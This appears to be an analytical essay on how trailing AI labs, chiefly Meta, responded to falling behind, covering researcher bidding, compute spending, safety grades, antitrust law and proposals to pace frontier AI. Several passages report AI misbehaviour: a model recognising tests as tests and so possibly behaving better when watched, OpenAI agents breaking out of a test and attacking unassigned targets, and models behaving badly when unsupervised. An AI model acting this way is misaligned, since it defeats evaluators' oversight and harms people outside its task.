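Amazon also backed a leading AI company while building its own models. It invested up to $8 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, alongside its own weaker Nova models. The Adept team became the core of the AGI Lab, a new research group in San Francisco. The lab released Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser. According to the technology site GeekWire, four of the five Adept co-founders had left Amazon by early 2026, including David Luan, Adept's former chief executive. Two of the four had gone to Meta.

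The lab had about 80 people at its peak. Amazon later closed its San Francisco site during a round of layoffs, after more than a dozen of the Adept recruits had left, GeekWire reported. Nova Act remained in use. This was a poor result for a deal that had cost more than $400 million, although some of the team's knowledge may have reached Amazon's other researchers.

Amazon had a better result from another deal that summer, in which it hired three founders and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a company that makes AI for warehouse robots, and licensed its models. GeekWire noted the similarity to the Adept deal. Pieter Abbeel, one of the founders, now leads the group that builds Amazon's base models. On 1 December 2026 that group released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agents. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026),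 Peter DeSantis, the head of Amazon's AI organisation, admitted that a year had passed since the last Nova release and that customers had been asking awkward questions.

Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and its competitors. The first two tests in the table use tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data, and DeepSWE is a public programming test.

| Model | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE |
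|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | 20.5% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | 60.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.7% | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | 55.3% | 7.3% | 69.2% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 28.1% | 1.2% | 56.6% |

Ergo matches the leading models on the public test, but Fable 5.2 succeeds more than three times as often on the longest private tasks. Ergo beats the previous generation of closed models on all three tests, so Amazon appears to be roughly one generation behind. The private results are Amazon's own and cover work from its businesses, which may favour Ergo. But Amazon probably didn't choose the tests to flatter its model, since it published the results for the longest tasks, where Ergo is far behind.

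Amazon says Ergo finishes a software task about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost, but doesn't advertise it as the best model. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) concludes that Amazon, like Microsoft, wants models of its own that are good enough for its needs and its customers'. Anyone can download Ergo, but larger companies that want to sell access to it need a separate agreement with Amazon. Even a model that trails the leaders is useful to Amazon if it brings customers to its cloud and chips.

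### xAI and Apple

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the company started well behind. His founding team came largely from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In August 2025, Musk said that many strong engineers were leaving Meta for xAI without what he called insane starting pay.

xAI put most of its money into compute. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, and then doubled it in about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said such a project would normally take about four years. To save time, xAI powered the site partly with gas turbines, which it ran for months before the county granted a permit. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company was spending about $1 billion a month. The next month its Grok 4 model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index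 with a score of 73, three points ahead of the best from OpenAI and Google. xAI had reached the frontier in two years, but it did not stay there for long, and about half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026.

Apple had enough cash to do the same but chose not to. In March 2025 it postponed a much-advertised new version of its assistant, Siri. It then lost about a dozen AI researchers within months, according to the Financial Times, after declining to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang. Bloomberg reported that morale among Apple's model builders had suffered because executives were considering using another company's models. If so, each departure made Apple more dependent on outside models, which gave the remaining researchers more reason to leave.

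In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had put the price at about $1 billion a year, enough to pay 16 researchers at Matt Deitke's reported average annual pay. Apple kept designing smaller models for its own devices, and spent about $13 billion on capital equipment in its 2025 financial year, less than a fifth of what Meta forecast for that year. Apple could be behind in AI without losing much business, because it earned its money from phones and people were not yet giving up iPhones over a weak assistant. Meta's advertising business was also not yet at risk, so the two companies acted differently largely because their leaders disagreed about what superintelligence was worth.

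### Start-ups that stopped

Smaller companies usually could not choose between bidding for researchers and waiting. Adept said that continuing with its plan would have meant devoting significant attention to raising money for its models, GeekWire reported. After Amazon hired some of its staff, Adept concentrated on agents for businesses. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world, according to the CMA, but it too turned to business customers. Character.AI kept offering chatbots but stopped developing its own models and used open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

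Some start-ups changed course without such a deal. Germany's Aleph Alpha decided in 2024 that building a European language model was not enough of a business and began helping companies and governments use AI, including other developers' models. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. It stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and built business software, much of it using DeepSeek's models. Axios reported that in June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who had invented the transformer with Shazeer and others.

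These companies fit the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a competitor quits once it can no longer expect to become the favourite. But they also ran short of money, which would have stopped some of them even if their prospects had been good. Their investors often did well enough from the exit. A founder who knows that Google or Amazon may repay the investors risks less by entering a race that only the richest companies can finish, so hire-and-license deals may draw more start-ups into the contest.

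### Sorting the responses

The responses fall into five types, and most of the large companies used several.

| Company | Bid for people | Bought compute | Used a rival's model | Specialised | Stopped building the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's | Fast, cheap agents | No |
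| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple | Very little | Little | Google's | Models for its devices | Largely |
| Inflection | No | Yes | No | Business customers | Yes |
| Adept | No | Some | No | Business agents | Yes |
| Character.AI | No | Some | Meta's | Chatbots | Yes |

Meta's response was therefore typical of a rich company in its position, and only the size of its offers to individuals was unusual. No company in the table bid for researchers without also buying compute, which makes sense if researchers need chips to be useful. The companies that kept going differed from those that stopped more in their access to money than in how far they trailed the leader. xAI started further behind than Inflection was in 2024, but Musk could raise billions. Apple is the exception, since it had plenty of money but declined to bid.

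These cases don't show which response works best. There are only five large companies, and a different decision by Apple or Amazon would change the pattern noticeably. The five are also well known partly because they kept competing. A company that quietly decided in 2023 that large models cost too much to build would rarely appear in a list of trailing labs, so the list overstates how often companies respond by competing harder. The four that did so each hired people and bought chips at about the same time, and Google also reorganised its laboratories. The cases aren't independent either. Amar Subramanya, a senior engineer on Gemini, left Google for Microsoft in 2025 and was at Apple by the end of that year, so three of the five companies competed for the same person within months.

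### Slowing down for safety

None of these companies is known to have slowed down after falling behind and given safety as the reason. Apple delayed its Siri upgrade because it was not reliable enough. The start-ups that stopped cited money, customers or the cost of training.

Google held its chatbot back before 2022, partly because executives thought it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards, the Wall Street Journal later reported. Google was ahead at the time. After ChatGPT overtook it, Google planned a faster review process and reconsidered how much risk to accept, the New York Times reported in January 2023. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since said the company was too timid about releasing AI. Anthropic likewise delayed releasing the first version of Claude in 2022, when it was one of the few companies with such a model, because it feared starting a race.

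In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter was published. Someone could consistently want every lab to stop and still prefer to compete if the others won't, but a pause would also have helped a newcomer like xAI catch up.

Suleyman presented Microsoft's superintelligence team as an effort to build safer models under human control. In November 2026 he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft kept racing towards the frontier, as Abhijith M B observed in *Really, really nervous* (2026).

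A trailing company could have slowed down without announcing it, for example by spending another month on tests, and outsiders would probably have blamed the delay on incompetence, so there may have been such cases. But a late company has a strong incentive to say it was being careful, because that excuse is easy to make and hard to disprove. Strikingly, none of these companies used it to explain why they were behind.

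## Effects on safety work and on a joint slowdown

In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed its Muse assistant for several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added. The only evidence for this account is Meta's own statement, though longer testing makes sense for an agent that acts on people's behalf. The delay also applied only to the assistant and not to Meta's models, since the company released new versions of Muse Spark in July, August and September.

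By then, Meta had spent more than a year bidding for other labs' researchers. Such bidding could make AI development more or less careful, depending on who moves, what they know and how their old employers react.

### How bidding could affect safety

A company that has promised a researcher $62.5 million a year has a reason to shorten its tests to get results sooner, as does a company that has just lost researchers and wants to show that it is still ahead. But labs were under pressure to test quickly before Meta's campaign. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies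 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic lost few people to Meta and refused to match its offers, so poaching is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic changed its commitments.

Bidding also raises the pay of safety researchers, because many of them have the software and training skills to work on making models more capable instead. Rich labs can afford to keep them, and OpenAI included safety staff in its August 2025 bonuses, but charities and public bodies have a harder time. An institute with $20 million a year for salaries can employ 80 people at $250,000 each but only 50 at $400,000. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, while OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness in December 2025. The OpenAI job is more senior, but the difference is large enough that public institutes have to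 rely on people who will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. This matters for any slowdown, because people outside the labs have to check that the labs are keeping to it.

Few of the people Meta hired in 2025 seem to have come from safety teams. In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg credited none of the eleven recruits with safety work. OpenAI's best-known safety departures came a year earlier and had nothing to do with Meta's offers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, moved to Anthropic after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Meta itself lost a group of specialists when it dismissed the staff it had hired from Virtue AI.

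The recruits brought some safety knowledge to Meta. Hongyu Ren, one of the eleven, co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply before it answers. Anyone at Meta could have read the paper, but Ren presumably also knew which versions of the method had failed. People who do post-training learn how to make a model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and Meta needed that skill as much as it needed their knowledge of reasoning. This expertise is probably the largest safety benefit one can reasonably expect from the hiring, though Meta has not said how much the recruits have contributed to its safety methods.

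Meta could also have slowed the industry by taking staff from OpenAI. Tadepalli's formula suggests that the effect was small. If OpenAI had 1,000 equally good researchers and lost 18 without replacing them, a year's progress would take about four days longer. If each of the 18 did the work of five ordinary colleagues, the delay would be about 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 within six weeks of the first departures. A longer delay would not necessarily have made anyone safer, since a leader with a smaller lead may take more risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

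### Meta's safety record

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta listed catastrophes it wanted to prevent and asked how much a model would help someone cause them. If a model would uniquely enable one, Meta would stop development until it had reduced the risk. If a model would help significantly but not enough to carry out the attack, Meta would keep it inside the company. Meta would release less dangerous models with suitable precautions. The word "uniquely" makes the strictest rule easier for a trailing lab to satisfy, because a trailing lab's models rarely enable anything that competitors' models don't.

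In July 2025, while it was hiring, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. The refusal can be explained without the new researchers, since Meta had been quarrelling with European regulators for years and had withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024.

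At the end of that month, Zuckerberg published his letter on personal superintelligence. Most of it was about giving people AI to pursue their own goals, but he also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A year earlier, he had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. Meta then kept Muse Spark closed, which stopped users from removing its safeguards and competitors from copying it, so the decision is weak evidence of which reason mattered more to Zuckerberg.

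Meta published more about safety for Muse Spark than for Llama 4, whose model card covered the most serious risks in a few paragraphs. It tested Muse Spark under a revised framework that also considered loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction. Apollo Research, an outside firm, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This is awkward for Meta because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Meta disclosed the finding but did not consider it a reason to withhold the model.

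The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison over time. Its index assesses companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Experts grade each company on public information and the company's answers to questions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

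| Edition | Companies | Meta's rank | Meta's overall grade | Best overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 6th | F | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | 5th | D | C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 6th | D | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 4th | A pass, no higher than C | C+ |

The first two editions describe Meta before the recruits could have changed much. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, summarizing IEEE Spectrum's coverage, says Meta was the only company to fail outright in 2024. In December 2025, after the spree, Meta still received an F for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very powerful AI. The Independent reported that four other companies also received an F and that none of the eight scored above a D. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described Meta's grades as among the worst possible.

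Meta rose two places in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking by July 2026, one of them because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic led the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. They depend heavily on what companies document and disclose, so Meta could have improved its rank by publishing better documents, and the recruits may have helped with that. But Meta also had new management and a closed model, and faced several more years of attention from regulators. The grades can't separate the effects of these factors.

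### Why labs cannot agree to stop bidding

An agreement not to recruit each other's researchers would have saved the companies a great deal of money, but it would have been illegal. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of companies not to call each other's employees with job offers. Steve Jobs, who then ran Apple, had warned Google's Sergey Brin in 2005 that hiring people from one of Apple's teams would mean "war". The six companies settled the same day the government sued and promised not to make such agreements for five years.

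The settlement gave the employees nothing, so about 64,000 of them sued together. Their economist estimated that the agreements had cost them around $3 billion in pay. Pixar, Intuit and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, but the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected that as too little. She approved $415 million in 2015. The two settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

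Facebook, as Meta was then called, was not a defendant. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, told the court that a Google executive had complained to her in 2008 about how many people Facebook was hiring and that she had declined to limit it. Google raised pay for its whole staff by at least 10% in 2010, when Facebook was one of its main competitors for engineers. Meta had seen fifteen years earlier how a company can gain by staying out of an agreement to limit hiring.

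The law has since become stricter in principle. In 2016 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would treat plain no-poach agreements as crimes. They replaced that guidance in January 2025 but kept the warning, and they also cautioned employers against sharing pay information, which can have the same effect as agreeing on pay. An executive convicted under the main antitrust statute can go to prison for up to ten years. But prosecutors have found no-poach cases hard to win, and a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita in 2022.

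A no-poach clause can be legal if it is a reasonably necessary part of a larger, legitimate project. Two labs that lend each other staff for a joint safety test might agree not to recruit those people while the test lasts. They could not use the test to justify a general agreement not to recruit each other's staff. Each company may also limit its own bidding, as Anthropic did when it refused to match Meta's offers, provided it decides alone.

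The same law makes a private agreement to slow down risky, because competitors who agree to release fewer or weaker products are restricting output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. An opponent quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The objection is fair in that a lab can always slow down by itself. Companies may also lobby together for a law that limits them all. US courts protect the right to petition the government even when the petitioners want less competition, but that protection does not cover an agreement among the companies themselves.

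An agreement between labs not to hire each other's researchers might even make AI less safe. Researchers who disapprove of what their employer is doing can threaten to leave, and the threat is stronger if other labs are allowed to hire them.

### What sought-after employees can demand

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the number passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Fortune (2026) described the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

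Meta staff signed the letter, most prominently Shengjia Zhao, MSL's chief scientist and a recruit from OpenAI. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* also names Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. Song co-founded Virtue AI, whose staff Meta dismissed soon after the letter, but the timing is not evidence that the letter played a part.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, Amodei signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's statement, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Meta is a better test of whether employees can change a company's position, because its chief executive disagreed with them. Zuckerberg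 publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown seven weeks after Zhao signed. Zhao may have had more influence in private, but he did not change Meta's stated position.

Employees have forced companies to change course before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft after the board dismissed him, and the board reinstated him within days. The OpenAI staff had power because Microsoft had jobs for them and nearly all of them were willing to go. They used it to overrule a board whose formal duty was to the company's mission, not its investors, and a planned sale of employee shares gave many of them a financial reason to do so.

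For a rough idea of what such a threat is worth, suppose a lab would lose $600 million by delaying a model for six weeks. If each researcher is worth $12 million a year to the lab, as in the earlier estimate from Tadepalli's formula, 50 of them would have to leave for a year to cost it as much. The real number is probably higher, because the lab could replace some of them. Unvested shares make researchers less willing to carry out the threat, unless the new employer replaces the shares. Leaving a careless lab also does little for safety if the researcher joins another one.

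In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a gentler kind of pressure. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think it will please Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about its importance. Amodei also has an interest in crediting his company with improving the others. If he is right, though, competition for researchers can raise safety standards as long as researchers care about them and have several good offers. A lab that wins people with money alone is under less of this pressure, which is one reason to think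 Meta's way of bidding was worse for safety than Anthropic's.

### Amodei's proposals and the objections

In the September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked targets nobody had given them. He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

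Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed that the four labs rarely agree on anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more skeptical. He agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A company in that position might want a slowdown that preserved its lead. xAI was well behind by then, so Musk did not have that reason to support one.

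On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the labs.
4. Labs would observe a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next.
5. The government would be able to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking training runs or releases.

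Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. The delay is short, but it shows that a leading lab can slow down a little without waiting for others. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for requiring labs to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

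David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over one family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models cannot. Congress could address much of this objection by exempting small models, although safety advocates answer that some small models are dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. The objection hardly applies to the speed limit, because a firm that adapts a model to sort invoices is not using it to build a more powerful one. It also applies poorly to Meta, which can easily afford auditors and should have welcomed the rules if they would protect large companies from start-ups.

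### Meta's answer

Meta did not welcome the calls for a slowdown. In his September post, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab had "the responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as it could train its models safely. He argued that a lab that neglects alignment (making AI do what people intend) will lose customers, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. A lab whose product does harm can also expect lawsuits. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, adds that Zuckerberg wanted a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators. Kitson calls this a tacit criticism of Anthropic, whose critics accuse it of wanting to use evaluators with close links to the company. Later that month, Zuckerberg repeated that a company worried about safety could pause by itself, according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), a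 Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

Customers punish some kinds of misalignment, such as an assistant ignoring instructions, but they are unlikely to notice a model that behaves well for them and badly when it works unsupervised inside a lab. Zuckerberg's partial answer was that labs should spend most of their compute on serving people instead of on AI that improves itself. That would reduce the danger if every lab did it, but he proposed no way to enforce it.

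Lawsuits can be expensive, but a company may not have to pay until long after it made the design decisions at issue. In August 2026, 20 years after Facebook opened to the public, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Amodei fears that misaligned agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Meta might survive a judgment of $300 billion, but most AI start-ups would go bankrupt long before they had paid it, so they have no reason to worry about the rest. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, which seems right for harms that are very large or hard to trace.

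Zuckerberg supported some common rules. On 29 September the heads of several companies agreed to a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had proposed the accord and circulated the draft. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it calls for four layers of safety controls at labs, including internal and external audits and board oversight. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI joined, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has no penalties or timetable. It closely fits Zuckerberg's view because it calls for each company to check its own work and lets each choose its own speed.

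In October he told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier, and he again rejected pacing. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that a slowdown is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could amount to no slowdown at all. This goes too far. If Meta is g months behind and the leaders slow to a fraction k of their former speed while Meta keeps going at that speed, Meta draws level after

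g / (1 − k)

months. With Meta six months behind, the leaders could work at half speed for a year before it caught them. If it were three months behind, they could do so for only six months. The hiring spree therefore made a slowdown harder in a way that has nothing to do with how careful Meta is. By helping Meta catch up, the recruits reduced the time that other labs could give up without its agreement.

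### What a slowdown would do to a trailing lab

Whether a trailing lab should want a slowdown that binds everyone depends on the rule and on which lab would otherwise improve faster. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability scale and the follower 90. In one case, the leader gains 30 points a year and the follower 20, perhaps because the leader's better models do more of its research. In the other, the follower has just finished a large data centre and gains 30 points a year while the leader gains 20.

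| Rule | Gap after a year if the leader is faster | Gap after a year if the follower is faster |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 0 |
| Everyone stops | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone works at half speed | 15 | 5 |
| Nobody may gain more than 15 points | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody may go above 110 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with no limit, all of these rules help a lab that is falling further behind the leader, and all except the ceiling hurt one that is catching up. Altman and Brockman's proposal is a series of ceilings, so it would give trailing labs a chance to catch up each time the leaders stopped to prove their safeguards. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a speed limit, and the lab whose models contribute most to its research would lose the most under it. In late 2026 that lab was more likely to be Anthropic or OpenAI than Meta.

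Zuckerberg seems to believe he is in the right-hand column. According to Forlini, Meta planned capital spending of $145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Its scores had also risen quickly over the summer. Meta had paid for fast progress too. If Matt Deitke's contract pays him 40% of the total in the first year, a slow year soon after he joins wastes much more of Meta's money than a slow year at the end. During a slowdown, Meta could still use its chips to run the Muse assistant and its advertising systems, so it would lose less than a lab that sold only the newest models.

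*You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that Zuckerberg does not want anyone to stop Meta from catching up. That is probably part of his reason, but he kept the same position in October, when he thought Meta had caught up, and Musk backed a slowdown while further behind. Zuckerberg also objects more generally to the leaders' plans. In July he said it was "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). Someone who thinks safety comes from many competing AIs will distrust an agreement among a few labs, wherever his own company ranks.

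Labs might keep bidding for researchers even under a binding slowdown. If capability were capped, a lab could still save money by reaching the cap with less compute, so it would still pay for people who knew how to do that. If labs had to prove that their safeguards worked before developing more capable models, the scarcest employees would be those who could prove it. A trailing lab would then have the same reason to hire them from the leaders as Meta had to hire the builders of reasoning models in 2025.
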